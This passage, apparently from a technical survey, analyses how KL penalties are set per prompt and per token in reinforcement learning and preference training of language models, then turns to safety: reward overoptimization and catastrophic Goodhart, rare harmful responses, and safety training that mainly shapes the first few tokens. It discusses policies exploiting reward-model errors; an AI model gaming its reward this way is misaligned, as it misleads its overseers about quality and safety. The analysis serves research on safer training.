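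A negative coefficient turns the KL penalty into a bonus for diverging from the reference model. At −0.04, the objective would gain 0.04 for every nat of divergence. A policy that always gave a response with a reference probability of one in a million would gain 0.55 from the KL term. The bonus applies only to rollouts that score above average, so the reward still has some influence, but the KL term no longer restrains the policy on those responses.

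Fan and colleagues tested this by widening the clip to ±0.08, which lets the coefficient fall to −0.04. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about audio and evaluated it on 1,000 questions.

| Range of the coefficient | Sound | Music | Speech | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 (GRPO) | 77.2% | 70.7% | 74.8% | 74.2% |
| 0.02 to 0.06 | 82.6% | 71.3% | 74.5% | 76.1% |
| 0 to 0.08 | 82.0% | 70.1% | 76.0% | 76.0% |
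| −0.04 to 0.12 | 84.1% | 69.5% | 73.6% | 75.7% |

With negative coefficients, accuracy rose on sound and fell on music and speech. Fan and colleagues interpret this as overly aggressive exploitation hurting generalization. They may be right, but a score of 76 percent on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the differences between the three ADRPO settings could easily be noise. Even the lead over GRPO is modest compared with this error.

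The ADRPO text experiments used models of 0.5 and 0.6 billion parameters. On the larger one, ADRPO's final reward was five times GRPO's. This ratio means little, though, because adding a constant to every reward model score would change it without changing how the responses rank. The same reward model provided both the training signal and the final score, so the comparison can't detect overoptimization. This matters more for ADRPO than for most methods because ADRPO relaxes the penalty on the responses that the reward model overrates.

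### Splitting a fixed reward among correct rollouts

Jia and colleagues propose reward budgeting, which keeps beta fixed and changes the reward. Each prompt has a total reward of 1, which the correct rollouts share equally. If k rollouts are correct, each earns 1/k, so the sharpness factor (the reward gap divided by beta) becomes 1/(k · beta). This has the same effect on the balance between reward and penalty as multiplying beta by k. The table shows the sharpness factor at beta = 0.001 with eight rollouts.

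| Correct rollouts | Reward budgeting | Dr. GRPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1000 | 1000 | 3024 |
| 4 | 250 | 1000 | 2000 |
| 7 | 143 | 1000 | 3024 |

Unlike GRPO and Dr. GRPO, reward budgeting pushes less as a prompt becomes easier, so that training doesn't keep sharpening the policy on problems it can already solve. For rewards of 0 or 1, Jia and colleagues prove that the expected update follows the gradient of a function of the success rate q whose slope, with G rollouts, is

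`[ 1 − (1 − q)^(G−1) ] / q`

With eight rollouts, the slope falls from 7 when success is very rare to 1 when it is certain. The proof leaves out clipping and assumes the rollouts come from the current policy.

At a high beta, this changes where the policy ends up. Suppose beta is 0.5 and the loss averages over eight rollouts. On prompts with reference success rates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.01, the KL at the optimum would be about 0.003, 0.02 and 0.03 nats, compared with 0.06, 0.33 and 0.08 with an undivided reward. The policy stays closer to the reference model on all three prompts, but the KL still differs widely among them. At beta = 0.001, the value that Jia and colleagues used with GRPO, the optimum hardly changes, because even a factor of 143 is more than enough for near-certain success.

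The results suggest that the benefit comes from the path of training instead. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with and without each change and averaged accuracy over five benchmarks:

| | Without reward budgeting | With reward budgeting |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty at beta = 0.001 | 59.9% | 66.5% |
| No KL penalty | 60.3% | 65.7% |

Reward budgeting raised accuracy by 6.7 points with the KL penalty and 5.4 without it. Its benefit probably didn't come from correcting uneven regularization, since it worked almost as well with no coefficient to rescale. It also raised the average scores of five other reinforcement learning methods by 3.2 to 4.9 points on the same model. Each setting used one seed, and a 10-point gain on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, is only three problems.

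For rewards other than 0 and 1, the method subtracts the group's lowest reward and divides the budget among the rollouts in proportion to what is left. This removes reward scale, so a small difference can matter as much as a large one. Suppose all eight rollouts are correct, and one earns 1.01 for being shorter while the rest earn 1. The short rollout receives the whole budget, and its advantage is 0.88, the same as if it had been the only correct answer. Jia and colleagues tested mostly 0-or-1 rewards and note that their results may not carry over to noisy or learned rewards.

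### What each method relies on

| Method | Signal | Higher coefficient when | Varies by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Developers' experience | Not specified, but low or zero for mathematics | Domain |
| beta-DPO | Policy's implicit reward gap | The gap is large | Batch |
| epsilon-DPO | Change in the likelihood ratio when beta changes | The policy has the pair the wrong way round | Pair |
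| DualLoop-DPO | Entropy and average KL | Either is high | Batch |
| ADRPO | Advantage | The response scored poorly | Response |
| Reward budgeting | Number of correct rollouts | The prompt is easy (through the reward) | Prompt |

Methods that rely on similar signals can adjust the coefficient in opposite directions. Beta-DPO raises beta where the policy is confident, and epsilon-DPO raises it where the policy is wrong. ADRPO holds the policy back on prompts where it usually fails, while reward budgeting holds it back where it usually succeeds. All four papers report better scores than their baselines. If uneven KL were what limited performance, methods that redistribute it in opposite directions should not all help. The gains may instead come from better schedules, larger updates early in training or a different emphasis among examples.

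Several of the signals also depend on the reward or the policy, whose errors the penalty is supposed to guard against. ADRPO relies on the reward, so an error in the reward weakens the penalty where it is most needed. The DPO methods rely on the policy in training, which can't easily tell a difficult pair from a mislabeled one. Wu and colleagues suspect a labeling error when the rejected response has a much higher implicit reward, but epsilon-DPO is likely to raise beta on such a pair and train harder on it. Chai checked whether high-entropy examples simply had noisier labels by having a judge evaluate 90 prompts three times. The judge changed its verdict about 7 percent of the time at every level of entropy, which suggests that they did not.

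None of these methods equalizes KL across prompts or sets a KL target for each prompt. DualLoop-DPO sets a target only for the average KL. The published comparisons report scores, entropy or average KL, so they don't show whether any of the methods narrowed or widened the spread of KL across prompts.

A trainer who wanted more even KL could give each domain its own controller, like the one Ziegler and colleagues used for a whole run. This is practical for domains because each batch contains many prompts from each one. A controller for each prompt would have far less information, since a KL estimate from a single rollout can be off by several nats and training may return to the same prompt only a few times.

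## Setting the coefficient for each token

Every scheme so far gives all the tokens of a response the same coefficient. Since KL adds up over tokens, a trainer can also give each position its own coefficient, beta_t, so that the penalty becomes

`E_{y~π} Σ_t beta_t · KL( π(·|x, y_<t) ‖ π_ref(·|x, y_<t) )`

With the preceding tokens fixed, each position has its own closed-form optimum. If Q(v) is the expected reward after choosing token v, the optimal policy gives v a probability proportional to `π_ref(v) · exp( Q(v) / beta_t )`. The log odds between two tokens therefore shift from their reference value by the difference in Q divided by beta_t, so a lower beta_t lets the policy move further from the reference model at that position.

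Lowering beta_t at a decision loosens the constraint on that decision only if each token's penalty includes its own divergence alone. Under the sequence-level gradient that Zhang and Ba describe, the penalty also includes the divergence of later tokens, weighted by their coefficients. In the earlier example of a theorem with two proofs, all the divergence comes after the choice of proof, so setting beta_t to zero at that choice would change nothing. The reinforcement learning methods below put the penalty in the loss, where each token is penalized only for its own divergence.

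Most of these methods are designed to improve reasoning or chat scores, although some token constraints are meant to preserve safety. The methods differ mainly in what determines beta_t.

### Weighting the penalty by certainty

Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, weaken the penalty wherever the reference model is unsure. They measure its certainty at each position as

`J = ( H_max − H ) / H_max`

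where H is the entropy of its next-token distribution and H_max is the highest entropy possible, the logarithm of the vocabulary size. J is 1 when the reference model puts all its probability on one token and 0 when it spreads its probability evenly. The coefficient is `beta_t = beta · J^k`, and the exponent k determines how quickly the penalty fades as certainty falls.

The rule was tested on addition, using an 85-million-parameter GPT-2 model trained from scratch to add numbers of up to seven digits, writing out each step. The model added two seven-digit numbers correctly 98.9 percent of the time, two eight-digit numbers 48.8 percent of the time and two nine-digit numbers never. The eight-digit failures usually came from a few "critical tokens", where the model copies the remaining digits from the previous line and must either write another digit or end the number. Dropping a digit there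 always made the final answer wrong. The model's certainty on these tokens was on average 0.13 lower than on the rest of the output.

Vassoyan and colleagues then trained the model by reinforcement learning on eight-digit additions, with beta = 5 and k = 150. With an exponent this large, the rule keeps 86 percent of the penalty at a certainty of 0.999 but less than a billionth of it at 0.87. The model learned faster and reached a higher accuracy than with a uniform penalty, though Vassoyan and colleagues plot the curves without giving final figures. Under the uniform penalty, the probability of the right choice at critical tokens often fell back to its starting value.

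The results were less impressive in a second comparison with nine random seeds per setting, where exponents from 10 to 500 beat the uniform penalty only slightly, with wide error margins. At k = 10,000, performance dropped sharply, probably because an exponent that large nearly removes the penalty even at a certainty of 0.999. The rule can only lower the coefficient, so some of its advantage may come from a weaker penalty overall, which a lower uniform beta would also provide.

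The rule doesn't help where the reference model is confidently wrong, because J is close to 1 there and the full penalty discourages the trained model from correcting the mistake. Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't account for overconfidence.

### Archer's two coefficients

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to reasoning models in *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning*. Their method, Archer, ranks the tokens in each response by the policy's entropy. The top 20 percent, which they associate with reasoning, get a KL coefficient of zero. The other 80 percent, which they associate with factual knowledge and word endings, get 0.001. Archer also uses a clip range of 0.5 for high-entropy tokens and 0.2 for the rest. The wider range lets the probabilities of high-entropy tokens change more in each round, and the zero coefficient lets them change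 more over the whole run.

The ranking is separate for each response because some responses have much higher entropy than others. With one threshold for a whole batch, as few as 4.34 percent of the tokens in a low-entropy response could count as high-entropy.

Archer did better than GRPO on every model tested. Its average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks was 67.1 percent on Qwen3-4B, compared with 61.6 percent for GRPO, and 74.6 percent on a 30-billion-parameter model, compared with 68.8 percent. But this GRPO baseline had no KL penalty and used different clipping, so these results don't show how Archer compares with using a uniform coefficient. An ablation on a 1.5-billion-parameter model is closer to that comparison because it varies only the coefficient on low-entropy tokens. It measures accuracy on LiveCodeBench v5, a set of programming problems.

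| Coefficient on low-entropy tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 26.6% |
| 0.001 | 29.4% |
| 0.005 | 26.2% |

The first row uses a coefficient of zero on every token, so penalizing the low-entropy tokens raised the score by 2.8 points. Without any penalty, entropy dropped quickly and the responses became repetitive. Liu, Wang and colleagues state that a uniform positive penalty slows learning and lowers final performance, but this ablation doesn't test that directly because it has no run with a coefficient of 0.001 on every token.

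The scores are also sensitive to other settings. Widening the clip range on high-entropy tokens from 0.5 to 0.6 lowered the score by 3.4 points, more than removing the penalty did. With a clip range of 0.2 on all tokens, accuracy was 27.7 percent, so the looser clipping probably accounts for part of Archer's advantage.

### Entropy and covariance in SENT

Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, also leave high-entropy tokens free, but their main concern is that training makes the policy too certain. Their method, SENT, uses three coefficients: zero for high-entropy tokens, 0.5 for most low-entropy tokens, and 2 for the low-entropy tokens that contribute most to the loss of entropy. To find these, it computes for each token

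`( log probability − batch average ) · ( advantage − batch average )`

which they call the covariance. Reinforcing a token that is already likely makes the distribution narrower, and so does discouraging one that is already unlikely. Both have positive covariance. An earlier method, KL-Cov, penalizes only the tokens with the highest covariance, 0.02 percent of the total in the settings that *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) lists. SENT uses the same share for its highest coefficient.

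That share may contain different tokens from the ones Cao and colleagues emphasize, which are high-probability tokens with high advantages. Suppose the average log probability is −0.3 and the average advantage is zero. A token with probability 0.99 in a correct rollout with an advantage of 1.73 has a covariance of 0.50, and raising its probability to 1 would increase the covariance only to 0.52. A token with probability 0.01 in an incorrect rollout with an advantage of −0.58 has a covariance of 2.5. The strongest penalty may therefore fall mostly on unlikely tokens sampled in failed rollouts, at positions where the policy gave another token high probability.

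SENT also orders the training problems. Before training, the model answers each problem eight times, and training starts with the problems on which its answers agree most. The table gives average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks for a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 37.9% |
| GRPO | 35.4% |
| GRPO with ordered problems | 42.1% |
| GRPO with KL on low-entropy tokens | 42.3% |
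| The same, with stronger KL at high covariance | 43.3% |
| SENT (ordering and both KL rules) | 43.8% |

The token rule alone beat the GRPO baseline by about 8 points, but that baseline was worse than the model before training. Ordering the problems reversed most of that decline without any token rule, and adding the rule then gained only 1.7 points.

SENT and Archer constrain the same kinds of tokens, but SENT's coefficient of 0.5 is 500 times Archer's. Archer did worse when its coefficient was raised to 0.005, starting from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model as SENT. These results don't contradict each other, because the tasks, response lengths and clipping differed, but neither value looks like a general recommendation. Cao and colleagues also didn't test applying SENT's average coefficient, about 0.4, evenly to all tokens.

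### Selective KL anchoring

*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) uses token coefficients to shorten responses. It scores each token by how many standard deviations its log probability is above or below the response's average. It then adds up the scores over windows of, for example, ten tokens and selects the highest-scoring windows that don't overlap. Tokens in these windows are "core", and the rest are "redundant".

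In one response, the word "Wait" scored +0.47 near the start, where it introduced a useful correction. It scored −4.13 much later, where the model rechecked a step it had already confirmed and generated 700 more tokens doing so.

Core tokens always keep the ordinary coefficient. Redundant tokens keep it too, unless the response is correct and exceeds a length limit. Their coefficient then drops to zero, and a second penalty lowers their probability in proportion to the share of the response beyond the limit. For a 3,000-token response with a limit of 2,000, that share is a third. The limit tightens during training.

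On Qwen3-0.6B, ordinary GRPO reached 42.3 percent accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks with an average of 4,461 tokens per response. Selective anchoring reached the same accuracy with 2,023 tokens. The KL coefficient can't account for the whole reduction. Removing the KL penalty lets the policy move away from the reference model, but only the second penalty favors shorter responses. Zeng and colleagues always change the two penalties together.

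For larger models, the baseline for selective anchoring is the original model instead of GRPO. Accuracy rose from 61.9 to 62.7 percent on Qwen3-8B and fell from 62.4 to 61.0 percent on Qwen3-4B, while responses became less than a third as long. The evaluation cut responses off at 8,192 tokens, which favors a model that writes shorter responses.

### Attention weights in token-weighted DPO

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, argue for holding the most important tokens hardest. They ask the reference model to compare two responses and name the better one, then measure how much attention its one-word verdict pays to each token of the responses. Attention weights are the numbers that determine how strongly a transformer draws on each earlier token. After averaging over both orders of the responses, they scale the weights to sum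 to 1 within each response. If a_t is the weight of token t and L is the response length, the coefficient is

`beta_t = beta · L · a_t`

The average coefficient is therefore still beta. Words such as "Yes", "No" and "True" get some of the highest weights.

The argument for strict penalties on these tokens is that they dominate the reward, so a policy can gain the most reward by exploiting them. But in DPO, the weight that makes a token's penalty stricter also multiplies its gradient. Huang and colleagues point out that the model therefore learns more from high-weight tokens. If each token's log probability could move independently, the log probability of a token with four times the weight would move four times as far in the first update. In practice, token-weighted DPO concentrates change on the tokens that are strictly constrained under its KL interpretation.

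Interpreting beta_t as the strength of a KL penalty doesn't settle whether important tokens should have higher or lower coefficients. *Se-DPO* (2026) also varies beta_t within DPO, but defines a token's credit as beta divided by beta_t, so the tokens with the most credit have the lowest coefficients. Both methods are meant to make training learn more from important tokens, but one is described as raising the KL penalty on those tokens and the other as lowering it.

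The derivation of token-weighted DPO is also approximate, because the weighted objective has no simple exact solution. Huang and colleagues bound the distance between their solution and the true optimum, but the bound is useful only when the weights are nearly equal. On one of their datasets, the highest weight in a preferred response averaged about 33 times the uniform weight, and when weights are that uneven, the bound allows almost any distance.

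The results against ordinary DPO, which uses a uniform coefficient, are mixed. The table shows scores for two 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models, with a language model as judge.

| Model and method | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | MT-Bench (1 to 10) | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-SFT, DPO | 22.9% | 17.7% | 6.54 | 38.5% |
| Base-SFT, token-weighted | 21.6% | 20.2% | 6.52 | 49.7% |
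| Instruct, DPO | 49.0% | 44.7% | 6.73 | 54.0% |
| Instruct, token-weighted | 60.8% | 58.3% | 7.19 | 52.1% |

Token weighting gained 11 points on Arena-Hard with one model and lost 2 with the other. On length-controlled AlpacaEval the pattern was reversed.

### One response under two rules

Suppose a user asks whether 91 is prime, and the response is "No since 7 divides 91", with each word or number as one token. The reference model is evenly split between "Yes" and "No" at the first token and grows more certain with each later token. The table shows the number that multiplies beta at each token under certainty weighting, with k = 50 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, and under token-weighted DPO, with invented attention weights that favor "No" and "7".

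| Token | Reference entropy (nats) | Certainty weighting | Token-weighted DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.69 | 0.04 | 2.0 |
| since | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 1.5 |
| divides | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.5 |
| 91 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.5 |

Of all the tokens, "No" gets the smallest coefficient under certainty weighting and the largest under token-weighted DPO. Suppose beta is 0.5 and the correct verdict, "No", earns a reward of 1 regardless of what follows. With a uniform coefficient, the log odds of "No" shift by 2, and its optimal probability is 88 percent. Certainty weighting shifts the log odds by about 45, so the policy always answers "No". Token-weighted DPO doubles the coefficient, which reduces the shift to 1 and the optimal probability to 73 percent.

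That last figure assumes the reward stays the same. If the reward gap at "No" doubles along with the coefficient, as Huang and colleagues' argument implies, the shift is 2 again and the optimal probability returns to 88 percent. The weight then cancels out of the optimum and affects only how fast the policy reaches it.

Archer and SENT use the current policy's entropy, so a token's coefficient can change during training. At first, both would leave "No" unpenalized. Once the policy answers "No" 99 percent of the time, its entropy at that position is only 0.06 nats, and "since" becomes the most uncertain token. "No" then gets a positive coefficient, which pulls the verdict back toward an even split. Archer's coefficient of 0.001 would have little effect, but SENT's 0.5 could undo part of what the policy had learned. Vassoyan and colleagues avoid this by using the entropy of the reference model,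 which stays fixed during training.

### Whether to free or hold influential tokens

These papers use "important" for different tokens, which accounts for much of their apparent disagreement about whether important tokens should be free to change.

| Method | Tokens it treats as important | Coefficient on them |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty weighting | Decisive ones where the reference model is unsure | Near zero |
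| Archer | The most uncertain fifth of a response | Zero |
| SENT | Confident ones that narrow the policy | High |
| Selective KL anchoring | Stretches of high confidence | Ordinary |
| Token-weighted DPO | Those a judge attends to | High |

The four reinforcement learning methods all apply at least as strong a KL penalty to confident tokens as to uncertain ones. Zeng and colleagues' core tokens are largely the same as Liu, Wang and colleagues' knowledge tokens, and both methods keep a penalty on them. Both relax the penalty on uncertain tokens, but for different reasons. Archer does so to let the policy explore, while selective anchoring does so in overlong responses to let the policy drop those tokens.

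Entropy and probability are also easy to confuse. A token with probability 0.1 may be one of ten equally likely options, or an unlikely choice at a position where another token has probability 0.9. *Which Tokens Matter?* (2026) argues that advice to emphasize high-entropy tokens is compatible with advice to restrain low-probability ones, and compares a token's surprisal, its negative log probability, with the entropy at its position. In the example, the surprisal is 2.3 nats in both cases, which equals the entropy in the first case and is about seven times the entropy in the second.

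None of these measures is the same as a token's influence on the outcome. A model may be unsure which of two synonyms to use when the choice doesn't affect the answer, or it may be certain of a false fact that makes the answer wrong. Cao and colleagues found that high-entropy tokens included many function words, whereas Liu, Wang and colleagues found that they were mainly words connected with reasoning.

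Disagreement remains over tokens like "No" in the example, which are both uncertain and decisive. The right choice seems to depend on how reliable the reward is. In the addition task, a program checks the answer and the reference model's uncertainty reflects a lack of practice, so relaxing the penalty on the token lets the policy correct itself. With a learned reward, relaxing it lets the policy exploit an error in the reward where its choice of token matters most. Huang and colleagues worry about this second case, although DPO's gradient makes their method a poor safeguard against it.

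Keeping the model close to the reference model on uncertain tokens also makes sense in supervised fine-tuning. The training data supplies only one continuation, and there is no reward to indicate whether the alternatives were worse, so there is less reason to let the model move away from the reference. *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) removes tokens with high entropy and high KL from the training loss. Their entropy still fell and their KL still rose as training changed the shared parameters, so the paper adds a KL penalty on just those tokens.

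A direct test would train one model with a lower KL coefficient on uncertain tokens and another with a higher one, keeping the average coefficient the same, and repeat both runs with a checked reward and a learned one. If the reward's reliability matters most, the lower coefficient should work better with the checked reward and worse with the learned one. The published comparisons can't isolate this effect because they change the reward, the algorithm and the average coefficient at once.

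### What differs between prompts

Token coefficients redistribute the penalty within a response, so most of the differences between prompts remain. If two prompts have responses with the same entropies, but one prompt's rewards are four times as large, a rule based on entropy assigns both the same coefficients. The log odds then shift four times as far at every position on the prompt with the larger rewards.

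Some of these rules cannot correct the unevenness between prompts, because they fix the average coefficient in advance. Archer exempts a fifth of the tokens in every response from the KL penalty, so the average coefficient is about 0.0008 for every prompt. The weights in token-weighted DPO always average 1.

Rules without this normalization can make the unevenness worse. Certainty weighting lowers the average coefficient on prompts where the reference model is unsure at many positions. These prompts are often hard, and a policy already needs more KL to succeed on them. A token rule can change how heavily that KL is penalized but can't reduce the amount needed. On a prompt that is hard because the reference model is confidently wrong, certainty weighting keeps the penalty at full strength. Two prompts with equal success rates can therefore end up with very different KL, depending on why the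 reference model fails.

*ARES* sets a base coefficient for each prompt according to whether it is easy, medium or hard, then multiplies it by a factor below 1 wherever entropy stays high over several consecutive tokens. This raised average accuracy on four multimodal benchmarks from 53.4 percent with GRPO to 54.7 percent. The experiment introduced both parts together, so it doesn't show which one helped. Because the base coefficient depends only on difficulty, it doesn't correct for differences in reward scale.

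## Safety on rare prompts

Rare prompts contribute little to the training objective, but in the closed-form optimum the KL penalty is no weaker on them than on common prompts, because a prompt's frequency multiplies both its reward and its penalty.

Rarity matters in real training because all prompts share one network, and training on common prompts also changes the responses to rare ones. If training never samples a prompt, neither the reward nor the KL penalty acts on it directly. A run of 1,000 steps with 64 prompts per step samples a one-in-10,000 kind of prompt about six times on average, but it has a 94 percent chance of never sampling a one-in-a-million kind.

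Reward models are also likely to make larger errors on rare prompts, because annotators compared few responses for those prompts. A KL penalty only partly helps. It keeps the policy's responses close to the reference model's, but the reward model may score even those responses inaccurately when the prompt is rare.

### What an average hides

A prompt with a frequency of 0.0001 and a KL of 10 nats adds only 0.001 nats to the average. Ordinary monitoring can't detect a change that small, because it is far below the sampling error of 0.16 nats that Amini and colleagues measured with one response to each of 512 prompts. A random set of 512 prompts also has a 95 percent chance of not including the rare prompt.

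Controllers that track average KL also fail to detect drift on rare prompts. With a target of 6 nats, even 1,000 nats on the rare prompt would account for less than 2 percent of the target. Chai's DualLoop-DPO used such a controller, and general preference training still made its responses less safe. To find drift on rare prompts, a trainer has to collect those prompts deliberately and measure their KL separately.

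### How much probability a KL limit allows

Suppose the reference model gives a harmful response with probability p and the policy gives one with probability q. The formula for the minimum KL is the same as for raising a success rate from p to q. Solving it for q gives the highest probability of a harmful response that a KL limit allows.

| KL on the prompt | Highest q if p is one in a million | Highest q if p is one in a thousand |
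|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 1.2% | 3.7% |
| 1 nat | 9.5% | 22% |
| 10 nats | 76% | 100% |

KL depends on the logarithm of the reference probability, so even an extremely rare response can become common at a moderate KL. To guarantee that a one-in-a-million harmful response stays below one in 100,000, the KL on that prompt would have to be limited to 0.000014 nats, which would rule out almost any useful training on it. This limit assumes the worst case, in which all the KL comes from making the harmful response more likely. Whether training comes close to that case depends on what the reward favors and on what the network learns from other prompts.

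### Responses that training never samples

Rare responses to common prompts pose a similar problem. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, point out that reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad response only when the policy samples it. As the policy improves, it samples bad responses less often, so training has fewer opportunities to lower their probability further. A one-in-a-million failure would still occur about a thousand times in a billion queries.

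RePULSe trains a second model to produce low-reward responses that the policy is still relatively likely to give, then makes the policy less likely to give them. It was tested in a small setting with a single prompt and two-token responses, where the total probability of offensive outputs can be calculated exactly. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced that probability quickly at first and then hardly at all. RePULSe kept reducing it, with almost the same average reward.

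The RePULSe experiments used models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters, trained on 20,000 prompts with a KL penalty at beta = 0.2 and beta = 2. At the same average reward minus KL penalty, RePULSe generally produced fewer very low-scoring responses. However, it needs about twice as much computation per step, and at lower values of beta, ordinary training with twice as many updates did much better. RePULSe also identifies bad responses by their reward model scores, so it can't find harmful responses that score too high.

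### Catastrophic Goodhart

Overrated responses are most dangerous when the reward has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of a reward above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove the result mentioned earlier, that a policy can then reach any expected reward within any KL limit. Their construction leaves the reference model almost unchanged but raises the total probability of rewards above t to c/t, where c is the desired gain. The expected reward rises by about c or more, whatever t is. The KL is roughly

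`(c/t) · ln[ (c/t) / P(reward > t) ]`

The table uses c = 10 and compares a tail that falls as 1/t³ with one that falls as `exp(−t)`.

| t | New probability of a reward above t | KL with the power-law tail | KL with the exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10 nats |

The KL needed for the same gain falls as rewards become more extreme if the tail is a power law, but stays close to 10 nats if the tail is exponential.

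Kwa and colleagues write the reward as true quality plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed and quality is light-tailed, some policies get arbitrarily high reward with about the same quality as the reference model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed beta, reward and KL are more likely to both keep growing. They are more worried about a cap on KL or a controller with a KL target. At a fixed KL, a policy can still raise its reward by exploiting more extreme errors, while exploiting them less often or letting the quality of its other responses fall. They argue that once the reward is large, letting quality fall yields more reward than exploiting the errors less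 often.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that lowering beta toward zero raises the optimal policy's quality without limit if quality and error are independent and both have light tails, quality has no upper limit, and the reward has a continuous distribution. However, they say that independence seems to fail in practice. In their example, the error averages zero at every level of quality but varies only among responses of middling quality. The highest rewards then go to middling responses with large errors, so strong optimization does not improve quality. They suggest that such dependence explains why experiments find overoptimization even though reward models appear to have light tails.

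The paper's tests used two open reward models. One model's scores for 16,000 texts from a chat model were approximately normal. The paper also describes a search for text with an unusually high score. A policy that produced the best result 1 percent of the time would have a KL of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in reward, whereas a heavy tail would allow a large gain at a small KL. But the chat model's texts began with random tokens instead of real prompts, so these tests can't rule out heavy-tailed errors on particular kinds of prompt. Rewards of 0 or 1 can't produce this failure because they are bounded.

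### Rényi penalties

Zhang and colleagues propose replacing KL with Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable order α above 1:

`D_α(π ‖ π_ref) = 1/(α − 1) · ln Σ_y π(y|x) · [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]^(α−1)`

The Rényi divergence of order α becomes KL as α approaches 1. At higher orders, large probability ratios count for much more. When the policy in the earlier example moves 1 percent of its probability to one-in-a-million responses, the KL is 0.08 nats, but the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 4.6 nats. With a limit of 1 nat, the probability of such a response can reach at most 0.13 percent at order 2, compared with 9.5 percent under KL. With a limit of 10 nats, it can reach 15 percent at order 2 and 76 percent under KL.

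At order 2, with a limit on every prompt, the optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by an amount proportional to how far its reward exceeds a threshold, and gives zero probability to responses below the threshold. A response 1,000 points above the threshold therefore gets a multiplier ten times as large as one 100 points above it. With a KL penalty at beta = 0.5, its multiplier would be `exp(1800)` times as large.

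Zhang and colleagues prove that a limit on Rényi divergence limits the gain in expected reward. They assume that the reference model's rewards on the prompt have a sub-Weibull tail, meaning the probability of a reward more than t from the mean is at most `2 · exp( −(t/C)^θ )` for some positive C and θ. This assumption allows many heavy tails when θ is below 1, but it excludes power laws like the one in the table. At order 2, a finite variance is enough for a bound, because the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality shows that the gain is at most the reward's standard deviation times `√( exp(D_2) − 1 )`.

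Both bounds limit how much the measured reward can be inflated, but they don't show that the responses are good or safe.

In the earlier experiments with stretched rewards, the stronger reward model's score typically rose and leveled off with Rényi divergence at orders 2 to 10. Adding heavy-tailed noise to the rewards gave a similar pattern. But every run used beta = 1, and Rényi divergence at these orders is never smaller than KL, so the same coefficient imposed a stronger penalty, which may explain some of the stability. The scores were also averages over 128 held-out prompts, so they are weak evidence about rare ones.

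### Imitating a demonstrator in unfamiliar situations

All these bounds depend on the reference model giving harmful responses a low probability. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) argues that this assumption is unsafe when the reference has only learned to imitate a trusted demonstrator. A language model trained on human text is roughly this kind of imitator.

An ideal Bayesian imitator averages over hypotheses about the demonstrator, weighted by how well each fits past behavior. In an unfamiliar situation, past behavior may not settle which hypothesis is right. Suppose one hypothesis has 99 percent of the weight and gives a harmful action a probability of one in a billion, while another has 1 percent and gives it a probability of one half. The imitator then gives the action a probability of about 0.005, and a policy that always takes it has a KL of 5.3 nats from the imitator.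 If the first hypothesis is true, the policy's KL from the real demonstrator is 20.7 nats, so the imitator's uncertainty makes the harmful action look far less unusual than it is.

The paper recommends a pessimistic imitator, which Cohen and colleagues developed in 2022. It assigns each action the lowest probability given by any sufficiently plausible hypothesis. If the true demonstrator is among those hypotheses, the imitator never assigns an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does, so a policy's KL from the imitator is at least its KL from the demonstrator. In the example, the imitator assigns the harmful action a probability of one in a billion and the safe action one half. A policy that always takes the safe action then has a KL of 0.69 nats from the imitator, compared with 20.7 nats for one that always takes the harmful action.

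These probabilities add up to only about one half, and the pessimistic imitator asks a human for help with the remaining probability. The paper acknowledges that this need for oversight may be a significant drawback. If the plausible hypotheses disagree completely, every action may get a probability of zero, and then every policy has infinite KL. The paper sums up the pessimistic rule as "Don't do anything I might never do", and an ordinary imitator's rule as avoiding anything it knows the demonstrator would never do.

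The argument assumes idealized imitators, and a language model doesn't maintain an explicit list of hypotheses. The argument still shows a weakness in the probability bound. If uncertainty raises a harmful response's reference probability from one in a million to one in a hundred, a KL of 1 nat allows the policy to give that response up to 36 percent of the time.

### Safety training and the first few tokens

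A context can be rare even when the prompt is common, because the context also includes the tokens written so far. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their safety-trained versions on harmful answers to 330 requests. KL between each model's two versions was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Safety training had mainly taught the models to begin with a refusal. The safety-trained Llama model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1 percent of the requests.

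The explanation resembles the one for unsampled prompts. Once a policy reliably refuses, it almost never writes a harmful opening, so training almost never reaches the tokens that would follow one. Qi and colleagues addressed this by training the Llama model on responses that start badly and then turn into refusals. KL from the base model rose at later tokens, and the model recovered from bad openings much more often. Its win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell only from 51.8 to 49.5 percent.

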